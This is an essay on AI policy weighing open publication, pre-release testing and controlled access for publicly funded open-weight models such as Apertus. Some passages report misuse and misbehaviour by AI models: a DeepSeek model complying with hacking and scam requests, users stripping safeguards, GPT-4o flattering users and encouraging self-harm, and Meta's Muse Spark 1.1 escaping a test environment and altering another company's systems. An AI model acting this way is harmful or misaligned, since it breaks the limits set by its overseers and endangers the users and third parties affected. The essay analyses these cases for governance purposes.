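Hedlin, writing in Tech Policy Press in September 2026, argues that the United States would make the world less safe by abstaining from releasing open-weight models. Businesses and researchers choose these models because they are often cheaper and because users can adapt them and keep their data in-house. Closed American models cannot fully meet that demand, so if American laboratories stop publishing weights, these users will turn to Chinese models, many of which have weaker safeguards. Hedlin would rather have the government pay for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety.

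CAISI's tests support the claim about safeguards. Just Security reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds. Comparable American models refused nearly all of these requests.

Better refusals would help most users, who do not modify the models they use. A bank that builds a customer service tool on a well-guarded model is less likely to end up with one that assists scammers. But Hedlin accepts that users can often remove safeguards easily, and criminals could still use the DeepSeek model even if a safer one were published. The argument is therefore stronger for ordinary users than for determined criminals, unless American researchers find protections that survive tampering. Hedlin thinks they are well placed to do so because the United States has the talent and most of the world's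 computing capacity.

He also argues on diplomatic grounds that China is more likely to accept joint rules on open models if the United States has strong open models of its own that the rules would also bind. Otherwise, Beijing could see a proposal for them as an attempt to hold back its industry.

Hedlin was writing about the United States and mainly about private laboratories. His argument applies to a smaller public funder only if the funder's model is good enough for people to choose it over a riskier one. Ticino chose Apertus for one job. A company that needs the best available coding model probably won't choose it, and Switzerland's decision to publish has little effect on what that company downloads. A public project may also have weak safeguards, as the first Apertus's HarmBench score showed.

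### Harm from a good that nobody can use up

In economics, a good is public if it is non-rival and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Unpublished weights are non-rival, but their owner can easily exclude people. They become a public good only when somebody publishes them, so calling them a public good cannot be a reason to publish them.

Non-rivalry also increases the harm weights can do, because a thousand fraudsters can use the same weights at the same time as easily as a thousand hospitals can. Supporters often reply that open-source software raised similar fears and turned out to be more secure, because many people could look for faults. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies and investors, makes this comparison and also argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

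The comparison has limits. Maintainers can correct a fault in open-source software and most users will want the correction, but a person who has removed a model's safeguards does not want them back. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* draws the same distinction, and the companies behind the letter acknowledge that altered models are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories also have an interest in the outcome, as they include Nvidia, Hugging Face and Arcee, the developer of Genesis-Science-1.

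R Street Institute's *Model Panic* offers a better reply by asking whether restricting one supplier controls a dangerous ability or only determines who has to look for it elsewhere. If a fraudster can download three models that write equally convincing emails, withholding a fourth protects almost nobody and deprives many legitimate users. This argument is a good defence of releasing Apertus, but a much weaker one of releasing Genesis-Science-1 if that model gains abilities no other open model has.

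### Access without publication

Besides publishing the weights, a government could give people access by running the model and letting everyone use it for free, or by giving the weights to approved institutions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on assessed risk and demonstrated safety. The 900 small organisations in the earlier example lost out because of the price, which a free public service would have removed without releasing the weights.

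Supporters can reply that the service would not stay free for long. Weights are non-rival, but the computers that run them can serve only a limited number of users at once, so the government would have to pay for every additional user or ration access. Users would also face the usual drawbacks of a hosted service.

Giving approved users access to the weights can meet many of these needs. Ticino needs its own copy of Apertus to keep its documents private, but it does not need everyone else to have one. The same is true of a laboratory that wants to rerun an experiment. Oman's internal model suggests that a government can pursue independence without publishing anything.

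Approval-based access excludes people whom nobody thought to approve. A student in Nairobi might want to adapt a model to a language its funder never considered, and she may not have an institution to vouch for her. Other countries would also remain dependent on the funder's goodwill, the problem that sovereign models are meant to solve. The extra value of full publication comes mostly from users like these. That value is hard to estimate in advance, and a funder should weigh it against the harm that unapproved users might do.

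### What taxpayers have paid for

Paying for a model through taxes gives people a claim to benefit from it, but not necessarily a right to download its weights. Taxpayers also fund weapons research and public hospitals' patient records, and few people think this entitles them to download those. Publishing the weights may be the best way to meet taxpayers' claim, but a public service or a medical discovery made with an unpublished model might also meet it. Taxpayers are also among the people whom a misused model could harm.

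The argument also fits poorly with who receives the weights. Anyone in the world can download Apertus, and its licence allows foreign companies to build commercial products on it without paying Switzerland anything. A Swiss taxpayer might be happy with that, as many are with publicly funded research that foreigners read for free. But then the reason for publishing is generosity or the general progress of knowledge, and it matters less that the Swiss paid.

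Publication is also in some tension with democratic control. Bertelsmann Stiftung wants public models deployed under such control, but a parliament can control only how a model is trained and how public offices use it, not copies on private computers abroad.

Supporters can answer most of these points by treating publication as a default rather than a right. The government would publish unless it could give a specific reason not to, as many freedom-of-information laws require for documents. This would guard against officials who withhold a model because it is embarrassing or they want to sell it. It would also put the burden of proof on those who fear harm, which matters a great deal when nobody can say whether the chance of a disaster is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

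## The view that release should depend on passing set tests

Supporters of release conditions want the government to choose the tests before it pays for a model, and to publish the weights only if the model passes. Their concern is that a government that publishes by default will find a reason to withhold a model only if somebody looks for one. Most of them write about private developers. The case for asking at least as much of a public funder is that the funder itself takes part in the release.

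### What a funder owes

Unlike a regulator, which decides what other people may do, a funder helps them do it. Swiss lawmakers who leave a Chinese model unregulated tolerate a risk that somebody else created, but CSCS helped create whatever risk Apertus carries by supplying its computing time. In ordinary morality, people are more accountable for harm they help cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and there is no obvious reason to treat governments differently.

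The funder's share of responsibility depends on whether the model would have existed without its support. Apertus almost certainly would not have. Arcee could probably build a large model on its own, so the Department of Energy is responsible mainly for what its data and scientists add to Genesis-Science-1, though that addition could be the most hazardous thing about the model.

Responsibility also depends on what the funder could foresee. Any grant officer can predict that some fraudsters will download a model, though not which ones. Both NTIA and the Apertus team foresaw that users could remove the safeguards.

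A funder can most easily set a release condition before it makes the award, when it only has to add a paragraph to the agreement and pay for the tests. Imposing the condition by law would take a parliamentary majority, and the law would have to suit every developer it covered. Once the model is published, it is too late for the funder to impose the condition. People who can prevent a serious harm with little sacrifice have a stronger duty to do so than people who would have to give up a great deal, and a funder can do so easily only until it signs the agreement.

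One objection is that states routinely fund basic science without being held responsible for every use of it. The US National Science Foundation helped fund the research that produced RSA encryption in the 1970s, and it would be unreasonable to blame it for today's ransomware attacks on hospitals. By the same reasoning, a computing centre should not be held responsible for what strangers do with Apertus.

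Part of the answer is that many people had to make many choices before a paper on number theory became a tool for extortion, while weights are close to a finished product that someone can misuse on the day they download it. The objection is stronger for models that really are research instruments, such as OpenEuroLLM's small reference models for comparing languages.

The objection also overstates how freely states fund science. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, introduced safety guidelines for genetic engineering nearly 50 years ago, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). Institutions that take its money for such work must follow them as a "term and condition of award" (NIH, 2026). They must register a biosafety committee and report significant accidents within 30 days. NIH is responsible for whether it required known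 precautions, but not for everything people do with a modified bacterium.

A funder's duty towards a model could have the same limits. If the government tests a model competently and a criminal later finds an ability that nobody expected, the blame belongs to the criminal. If the government knew of the danger and ran no tests, it shares the blame.

### Four proposals

Four recent proposals would make the release of weights depend on tests. They differ in what a developer gains by passing, and only Hedlin's was designed for governments that fund models.

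Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote *Beyond the Binary* in 2025 and circulated it as a preprint in February 2026. The paper proposes tiers of release that would leave most models fully open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as only vetted researchers can use the records in medical databases such as UK Biobank. Others might work with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. A model that failed every tier would stay unpublished.

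This scheme needs thresholds, but none are generally accepted. The Centre's researchers want government AI safety institutes to write them with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers could then submit a safety case, a structured argument that sets out precise claims about a model's safety and the evidence for each. The researchers argue that the thresholds should be the same for everyone, and cite an example from 2025. Anthropic applied extra protections to its Opus 4 model because it might help with weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that one developer's caution achieves little if the next developer uses a different standard.

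*Beyond the Binary* recommends that public funders pay for research on safeguards, release evaluations and which parts of an AI system add most to the risk. It does not recommend that they write the tiers into their grants, though a funder could easily do so.

The American government's voluntary review of new AI models excludes open-weight ones, perhaps because, as Tech Brew suggests, users can remove any safeguards the review approves. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that open and closed models should face the same review. He wants Congress to make the review compulsory, continue it after deployment and ban models that fail. Any model sold or distributed in the United States would have to comply, wherever it came from.

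MacCarthy's best example is the behaviour of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 during a cybersecurity test, when it got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this in August 2026, some weeks after it had put the model on sale. MacCarthy reports that Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and he sees no reason why that should mean less thorough testing. A model that breaks out of its test environment is a danger even to users who have no wish to remove its safeguards.

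MacCarthy is less convincing about deliberate misuse. He answers the complaint that users can strip an open model's safeguards by saying that people can sometimes strip a closed model's too, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. This is a fair defence of safeguards, but reviewers who test only the guarded version may approve a model that is dangerous without them. MacCarthy cites a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who asked an unguarded Chinese model how to make a dangerous virus and got an answer. He does not report whether the answer was correct or any better than a textbook, which a useful test would have to establish.

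Critics also say that a ban would be unenforceable because people share published weights around the world within minutes. MacCarthy answers that American law can reach hosting platforms and cloud companies, and that a ban would at least push a dangerous model to the margins, as gun laws do with guns. A public funder can avoid most of this dispute by testing a model before publishing it. If the model fails, the funder can withhold the weights and has no published copies to track down.

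Hedlin favors financial incentives over a ban. His main proposal is an advance market commitment, a promise to pay a set sum to anyone who delivers a product that meets published criteria. Donor governments have used such promises to speed up vaccines for poor countries. The US government would set criteria for performance and safety, and pay American laboratories only when they delivered open-weight models that met them. It would take no shares in the companies, to limit conflicts of interest. He thinks the commitment would need to be tens of billions of dollars. He would also have agencies prefer secure, capable American open-weight models when they buy AI, building on the Genesis Open Models Initiative.

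Paying on delivery gives the government far more leverage than most current programmes have. CSCS had already provided its computing time before anyone could test Apertus, whereas a laboratory under Hedlin's scheme would still be waiting for its money. But a laboratory whose model fails gets nothing and still has the weights, which it may publish anyway to win customers or attention. The contract would therefore also have to require entrants to submit a model before publishing it and to hold back one that fails on safety. The government should probably treat a model that fails only on performance differently, since publishing a mediocre model does no harm.

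Leading American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on safety and on preventing theft of their models. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, proposes a condition in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*: any laboratory that claims this protection must publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule matters because American open releases have been sporadic, and a business will not build on a series of models that might stop.

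Some critics would reject the bargain. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the laboratories' request for an exemption a "ruse". A public funder does not need to settle that argument, because it can offer money or computing time instead of immunity.

Requiring models to pass set tests would still be hard to combine with a fixed release schedule. If each of the Swiss team's twice-yearly versions spent three months in testing after the team finished it, the next version would be due about three months after its release. Officials who have announced a date will also be reluctant to miss it. A funder that wants both a schedule and a test should fix the date when a finished model goes to the testers, and let the release date depend on the result.

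| Proposal | Who sets or runs the tests | What passing brings | What failing brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Binary* | AI safety institutes, with specialists | A more open tier | Restricted access or no release |
| MacCarthy | The US government | Access to the American market | A ban |
| Hedlin | The US government | Payment | No payment |
| Manhattan Institute | Independent evaluators | Publication, as the price of antitrust protection | No publication until the model passes |

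All four need testers who can do the work in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found this weakness in a framework that would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory before release. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a model, and if it had too few staff to meet its deadline, the developer could release the model before the evaluation was finished. A funder can reverse this default by requiring test results before the weights are released, but it must then ensure there are enough testers to prevent indefinite delays.

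The developer also needs to know what the tests check for. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, complained in August 2026 that America's allies cannot see the benchmarks in the federal review and so cannot tell what counts as safe. A grant applicant would be in the same position if the funder kept its benchmarks secret. The funder can keep individual questions about weapons private while publishing the kinds of harm it will test for and the level at which it will refuse release.

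### Conditions on dangerous biology

American funders have already tried a similar approach with research that could make a germ more dangerous. Supporters say the research helps scientists design vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve. Critics fear that an altered germ could escape from a laboratory or that somebody could misuse the findings.

In 2024 the US government issued a policy that brought dual-use research of concern and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential under one review system. Universities prepared to start complying on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The officials took more than 14 months to do so.

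The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. It defines this research by seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, where the result could seriously harm society. Research that might produce one of these outcomes can still be funded, but only after a single independent body has reviewed it and advised the funding agency. The body should finish within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in urgent cases.

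Before applying, scientists must state in writing whether their project meets the definition. If it might, they and a panel at their institution weigh its risks and benefits and plan how to keep it within the rules. Each year, the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists report no problem. If a funded project becomes dangerous, the lead scientist must stop work at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current funding and be ineligible for future funding for up to five years.

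A funder of AI models could borrow several of these rules. The audits would suit a model like Apertus, whose developers judged it themselves. Losing future eligibility would be a threat to a team that wants more computing time. The 24-hour rule could apply when a half-trained model shows an ability that nobody planned for.

AI funders also have an advantage over biologists. A panel reviewing a biology experiment has to forecast what it will produce, because any dangerous pathogen exists as soon as the experiment succeeds. Model developers can keep the finished weights on a secure machine and measure what the model does before anyone else has a copy.

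The new biology policy leaves the gap for AI open. It exempts purely computational research, including the development of models that design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. It does cover plans to make a dangerous computer-designed agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy calls for officials to monitor AI but does not ban its use in hazardous projects. A federal agency could therefore refuse to fund an experiment on a virus but still fund an open-weight model that helps people plan such an experiment.

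### How well the biology reviews have worked

There is little evidence that such reviews prevent accidents, partly because nobody can count accidents that did not happen. The 2024 policy was replaced before anyone could assess its effects, and its successor is still being set up. Under the new policy's timetable, the independent body was due in mid-October 2026 and the agencies' detailed guidance in mid-November, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their panels.

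The drawbacks are easier to see. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a notice to grant holders, kept suspect projects on hold until the agency had written its own requirements. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a September report on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), counted 40 projects that had stopped in 2025 and not resumed. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Some of those projects may deserve closer review, but a rule aimed at engineered pandemics has probably held up a good deal of ordinary medical research.

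Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter control, thinks the policy could turn out "too permissive" or "too restrictive" depending on how agencies apply it, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology supports oversight but expects the policy's broad categories to impede work on future outbreaks (ASM 2026). Its strategy chief told CIDRAP that he would rather see investment in safe laboratories and training than a ban (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

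A funding condition also applies only to those who take the money. The new policy asks institutions that receive federal life-science money to report risky work that others pay for, but its ban covers only federally funded work. A separate American rule requires checks on synthetic DNA orders, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* criticizes the rule for covering only federal grantees. The organization wants Congress to extend the checks to everyone. An AI funder could likewise hold its own grantees to a standard, but Arcee's competitors or a Chinese laboratory may ignore it.

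The older NIH guidelines have lasted much better. NIH is now redrafting them to cover all biohazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research. Their long life shows that scientists can work under conditions on public money when the rules are clear and the requirements increase with the danger, though it does not prove that the guidelines made anyone safer. The gain-of-function rules have been neither clear nor stable, and a funder that attached similarly vague rules to AI grants could expect similar stoppages.

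### When a test is worth its delay

Testing takes time and sometimes blocks the release of a good model, so a funder needs a way to decide when it is worthwhile. Suppose a government will publish a model unless it fails a test. The model is hazardous with probability p, publishing a hazardous model would cause a net loss L, and the test detects a hazardous model with probability s. Testing then prevents an average loss of p × s × L.

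If the model is safe, which has probability 1 − p, testing brings only costs. With probability f the test raises a false alarm, the government withholds the model and the public loses its whole benefit, B. Otherwise the model comes out t months late, and the public loses a benefit of b for each month. The test itself costs c. Testing pays if

psL > (1 − p)[fB + (1 − f)bt] + c

The values in this example are invented, with money in millions of euros. The model has a 2% chance of being hazardous, and the loss would be 1,000. The test catches 60% of hazardous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. The model is worth 100 to the public over its life, or 2 a month. The test takes three months, about the target for the American biology reviews, and costs 1. The left side is 0.02 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 12. The right side is 0.98 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2 × 3) + 1, or about 11.5, so the test is only just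 worth having.

| Change to the example | Loss avoided | Cost of testing | Does the test pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 11.5 | Barely |
| Loss L is 200 | 2.4 | 11.5 | No |
| Detection rate s is 30% | 6.0 | 11.5 | No |
| Hazard probability p is 1% | 6.0 | 11.6 | No |
| Delay t is one month | 12.0 | 7.8 | Yes |
| L is 200, with no delay and 1% false alarms | 2.4 | 2.0 | Yes |

The loss in this calculation has to include only the harm that releasing the model would add. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* gives reasons to think this added harm is small for biological and chemical weapons: closed models and foreign open ones can supply much of the same text, and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. If that is right, L for another general-purpose model may be much closer to 200 than to 1,000.

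Halving the test's detection rate weakens the case for testing as much as halving the loss does, and a test that ignores tampering could easily miss half the hazards. False alarms account for nearly half of the value lost through testing in the original example, since each one discards a model worth 100. A second opinion on every failed model would therefore be worthwhile, even if it took another month or two.

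Faster testing helps more than one might expect. The voluntary American review gives the government 30 days with a closed model, according to Park's *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*. In the original example, a test of that length would be well worth the delay. Developers can also cut the added delay to almost nothing by letting testers start on early versions while training continues.

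The formula assumes that the government would otherwise publish the model untested. If the chance of a hazard were 10%, publishing untested would have an expected benefit of 90 and an expected loss of 100, so a cautious government would withhold the model. With the same three-month test, it could publish models that passed, for an expected net benefit of about 39 after allowing for hazards the test would miss. In that case the test would make open release possible, and people who want open weights would have the most to gain from it.

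Nobody knows p or L beforehand, but a funder can estimate them roughly by comparing the new model with the best open-weight models already available, which takes days or weeks. If the new model is no better at anything dangerous, as seems likely for Apertus, the funder can publish without waiting for a long review. If it is clearly better at planning experiments with pathogens, as Genesis-Science-1 might be, a three-month review by specialists would be worth the delay.

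## The view that hazardous models should stay under controlled access

A test before release can only measure what people know how to make a model do at the time. Some researchers therefore want developers and governments to withhold the weights of the most hazardous models and let people use them in other ways. These researchers accept open release for ordinary models, though they disagree about which models are too hazardous for it.

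### Why good test results may not be enough

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early case for controlled access in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They thought open release had done far more good than harm until then, and they did not call any existing model too dangerous to publish. But they expected some future models would be, "at least initially", because those models could help somebody build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

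The argument for keeping hazardous models under controlled access is that nobody can undo a model's publication or supervise modified copies, and that later techniques may bring out abilities the original tests missed.

A company that hosts its model can correct a mistake after release. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI cannot restore an earlier version on those users' machines or see what they do with the model.

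This view differs from the demand for set tests mainly in its premise that later techniques can reveal abilities the tests missed. Seger and colleagues call this a "capability overhang", an ability that goes unnoticed in a model until someone finds the right prompt or connects the model to the right software. People sometimes find such abilities many months after release. If the weights are on a government server, testers can try each new technique and restrict the model if the results are bad. Once the weights are public, testers can still measure the danger but can't restrict the existing copies.

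A government that hosts a model this year can still publish its weights next year. Withholding the weights therefore has some value whenever the danger is uncertain and likely to become clearer, but it means losing any benefits that only publication could have brought in the meantime.

Seger and colleagues wrote mainly about private laboratories. A common complaint about closed models is that a company decides who may use them and how much users pay. A public funder can at least make access free. Many people will also benefit from a model without using it. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery system that could also design poisons. An approved team could run it under supervision, and everyone could have the medicines it discovers.

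### Ways to use a model without publishing it

The simplest arrangement is to run the model as a public service on state computers. Users can send prompts, build software on the model through an API and, if the operator allows it, fine-tune the model. Like any hosting company, the operator can monitor use, block people and withdraw the model. Users cannot examine the weights, which rules out most research into how the model works internally. Seger and colleagues suggest special APIs that would give trusted researchers wider permissions. Casper and colleagues note that operators who allow fine-tuning through an API cannot yet reliably detect users who disguise harmful training data.

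Vetted researchers who download a model can do nearly everything that publication would allow, including running it privately, inspecting it and modifying it. The funder knows who has a copy and their stated purpose, but sees nothing after that unless they report back. Control then depends on contracts and on the recipients' own security. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and the weights leaked onto the public internet within weeks. Seger and colleagues recommend putting a unique fingerprint in each copy, which could help investigators trace a leak. Casper and colleagues report that developers still struggle to make such marks both hard to notice and hard to remove.

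Seger and colleagues describe a form of staged release in which a developer offers increasingly large versions of a model through an API, watches how people use each one, and fixes problems before releasing the next. If the developer has to add many safeguards along the way, it has a good reason not to publish the weights, since users could then remove all of them. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer who offers fine-tuning at an early stage would usually leave it unrestricted, to learn what people might do with the open version. With a hazardous model, that is sensible only if the early users are few and well known to the developer. Staged release normally ends with publication of the weights, so a funder worried about undiscovered abilities might have to stop the process at an earlier stage.

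Splitting a model puts some of its layers on the user's computer and keeps the rest on a server. The user cannot run the model without the server, so the funder can see when people use it and can cut them off. This is slow, because a language model produces text one token at a time and the two computers must communicate for each token. If each exchange took a twentieth of a second, communication alone would add 50 seconds to a 1,000-token response. Splitting may also fail to protect the weights. In work on small models, attackers have easily reconstructed small hidden portions. Casper and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know how the difficulty of reconstruction changes with the size of the model or the share hidden.

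A hardware lock would allow a model to run only on approved chips. An office like Ticino's translation service could then process confidential documents on its own premises without being able to pass the model on. The funder would know which machines could run the model, but would not need to see the prompts. Casper and colleagues doubt that this would suit more than a few specialised uses, because it requires secure hardware that poorer developers may be unable to afford. They are also cautious about encrypting the weights so that a computer can run the model without revealing them. Current systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and the smaller Apertus model has 8 billion.

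Casper and colleagues discuss splitting, locking and encryption as possible steps towards open release. A funder that has a hazardous language model today can in practice only host it or give copies to people it trusts, short of publishing it.

### The Swiss supercomputing centre's service

CSCS launched a hosted service alongside the release of Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, and anyone could also download the weights. Scientists need an active CSCS project to use the service. According to CSCS's documentation, *LLM Inference API Service*, a project exchanges part of its supercomputer time for access. At July's rate, 2,000 hours on one supercomputer node could be exchanged for 5,380 Swiss francs' worth of use.

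CSCS also chooses which models to offer. It withdrew the two original Apertus models on 21 October and three outside models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on 16 November. An operator can retire a model for all its users in a day. Scientists who need the original Apertus to repeat an experiment can still run it because its weights are published. A funder that does not publish its weights should promise to keep old versions running for some years, unless it finds a safety reason to stop.

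The service does not record prompts or responses, so CSCS can see how much of its allocation a project has used but not what its members asked. This is a good rule for Apertus, because recording prompts would reduce researchers' privacy without stopping a malicious user, who could download the weights instead. Users of a service for a hazardous model would have to give up some of that privacy.

The Swiss arrangement shows that a state can both publish weights and run a public service. A state could also publish one model and only host another, using the same machines and staff. But the CSCS service is for its own users and, through them, Swiss academics. It would need to reach many more people to replace an open release.

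### Models of genomes and proteins

The idea of controlled access is most developed in biology. Some biological models learn from genomes or proteins instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict how molecules will behave or to design new ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that these models cannot detect a user's intent or refuse a request. Most of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model.

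In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026), Carter and Butchello propose four levels of risk. They would publish the complete model only at the lowest level. At the other three, they would allow wider access through an API than by download, because an API's operator can watch for misuse.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
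|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether proteins interact | Everyone | Everyone |
| Low | Learns from varied genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| Medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Learns from dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

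At the low level, an institutional email address might be enough for a download. At the medium level, the provider might also hold a video call or check an identity document, and look for publications. At the high level, it would verify the project, for example through grant documents or a colleague. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) draws on banks' anti-money-laundering checks and would add screening of the model's outputs and monitoring for behaviour that does not fit the user's declared research.

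Carter and Butchello advise funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms. This would suit a public computing centre, which has machines to offer and could make managed access the less expensive option. But much of the system needed to control access does not exist yet. *BioTIER* (2026), which recommends access for verified scientists, notes that neighbouring fields already check institutional affiliations but that nobody has systematically introduced such checks for AI biosecurity.

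A funder could also control the hazardous data instead of the weights. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites two models, ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers left certain viruses out of the training data, which made both models worse on tests about viruses. Some of the same researchers later tested a modified Evo 2 and found it better than the original at predicting the genetic sequences of human viruses. Leaving data out of training therefore gives limited protection if the data is easy to get elsewhere.

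Bloomfield and colleagues would sort new pathogen data into five levels. The lowest, which covers the vast majority of biological data, would carry no restrictions. Scientists would use data in the two highest levels in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their own code and can take out only checked results. Developers could then publish more models openly, since anyone trying to add a dangerous ability would lack the data to do so.

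This plan has gaps. It covers only new data, and some models can already use a virus's genetic sequence to predict how well it will spread, without the laboratory measurements that the plan restricts most tightly. It also requires controlling weights, because Bloomfield and colleagues would not let researchers take away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Even so, it might suit the Department of Energy, which decides what its laboratories contribute to Genesis-Science-1. The department could leave sensitive collections out of the published model's training data and train a second version on them for approved scientists to use on government machines.

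### Outsiders, leaks and gatekeepers

Vetting favours people who already have credentials. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that the usual signs of legitimacy work against new or poorly funded organisations, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria, and one expert they interviewed wanted a person rather than an automatic check to judge applications. They also argue that an API can reach people a download would not, because it requires less technical skill and no expensive chips. A student in Nairobi may be better off with a free account that lets her fine-tune a large model than with weights she cannot afford to run, although a foreign government could close her account for reasons unrelated to safety.

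Security may also fail. A government server holding valuable weights would attract foreign spies, and every approved download creates another place from which the weights could leak. Supporters can reply that a leak is no worse than publishing the weights at the start. That is true if the leaked weights become public, but a thief who keeps them secret is a harder case, because he has the model while many of the people who might defend against him do not.

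The most serious objection is that the state would become the gatekeeper of research. Seger and colleagues warn of "independence by permissions", in which scientists work freely but only on questions that their access allows. Their warning is about companies, but a government may also prefer not to help someone study its model's political bias. NIH committees already control access to human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months to decide on requests, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions and of attempts to block unwelcome research. Appeals against the committees' decisions are difficult or impossible.

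In response, Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteed deadlines, appeals and an arbiter who is neither hostile to scientists nor their patron, which would rule out the funder. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators, rather than developers, run the tiers of access. Either arrangement would be fairer than letting the team that built the model decide who gets access, although a regulator would still answer to the government that funded the model.

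### When an equal model is already public

Controlled access protects very little if people can download an equally dangerous model elsewhere. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* warned in 2024 that if other capable countries kept publishing model weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restriction alone may reduce what governments can see without reducing the risk in proportion. If a state service turns someone away, they can run another model at home, where nobody will notice what they ask.

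The objection is strong for general-purpose models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes an August 2025 test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, in which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. By December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the gap at about three months.

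Supporters can answer that the government should withhold a model's weights only while the model is clearly more hazardous than anything the public can already download, and should review the decision every few months. This fits the position of Seger and colleagues, who supported restricting access "at least initially" and expected some models to become safe to publish as society's defences improved.

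Whether controlled access is worth setting up then depends on the length of the lead. To use invented figures, suppose that publishing a model would bring €2 million a month in benefits and cause €1 million a month in expected harm, and that controlled access would preserve €1.4 million of the benefit and prevent the harm. Controlled access is better by €0.4 million a month, until somebody else publishes an equal model and the harm happens anyway. If the vetting system costs €2 million to set up, it pays for itself after five months. The government should therefore publish if its lead is three months, but with a two-year lead it would gain €7.6 million by holding the weights back. A country that already runs a service like the Swiss one would have less to set up, so a shorter lead would justify controlled access.

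By this standard, controlled access could be worth setting up for Genesis-Science-1, which might have a long lead in some fields, but not for Apertus, which has no lead in any.

If a moving threshold lets every developer publish a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, small increases in danger can add up to a large one, and the least careful developer determines how quickly this happens. A government could guard against this by setting a fixed ceiling and keeping any model above it unpublished, whatever others had released. But a ceiling that only one country observed would hold back its own researchers and protect almost nobody, so it makes sense only if other governments and companies agree to the same one.

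## What past open releases show about misuse

Withholding a model's weights is worthwhile only if publishing them would let people do more harm than they already can. Open image models have clearly made sexual abuse imagery easier to produce. The evidence that open text models have increased crime is much weaker, and there is no public record of a biological attack that depended on one.

### Estimating what a release adds

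*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk. The first three are to identify who might do harm and how, how much of that harm already happens without open models, and what defences exist without them. The last three are to assess what risk open models add, how easily defenders could respond, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

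Long before language models existed, for example, criminals were sending phishing emails in bulk to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Email filters block many of these emails, whether a person or a model wrote them. An open model that writes better phishing emails adds only the harm from the extra emails that get past the filters and fool somebody.

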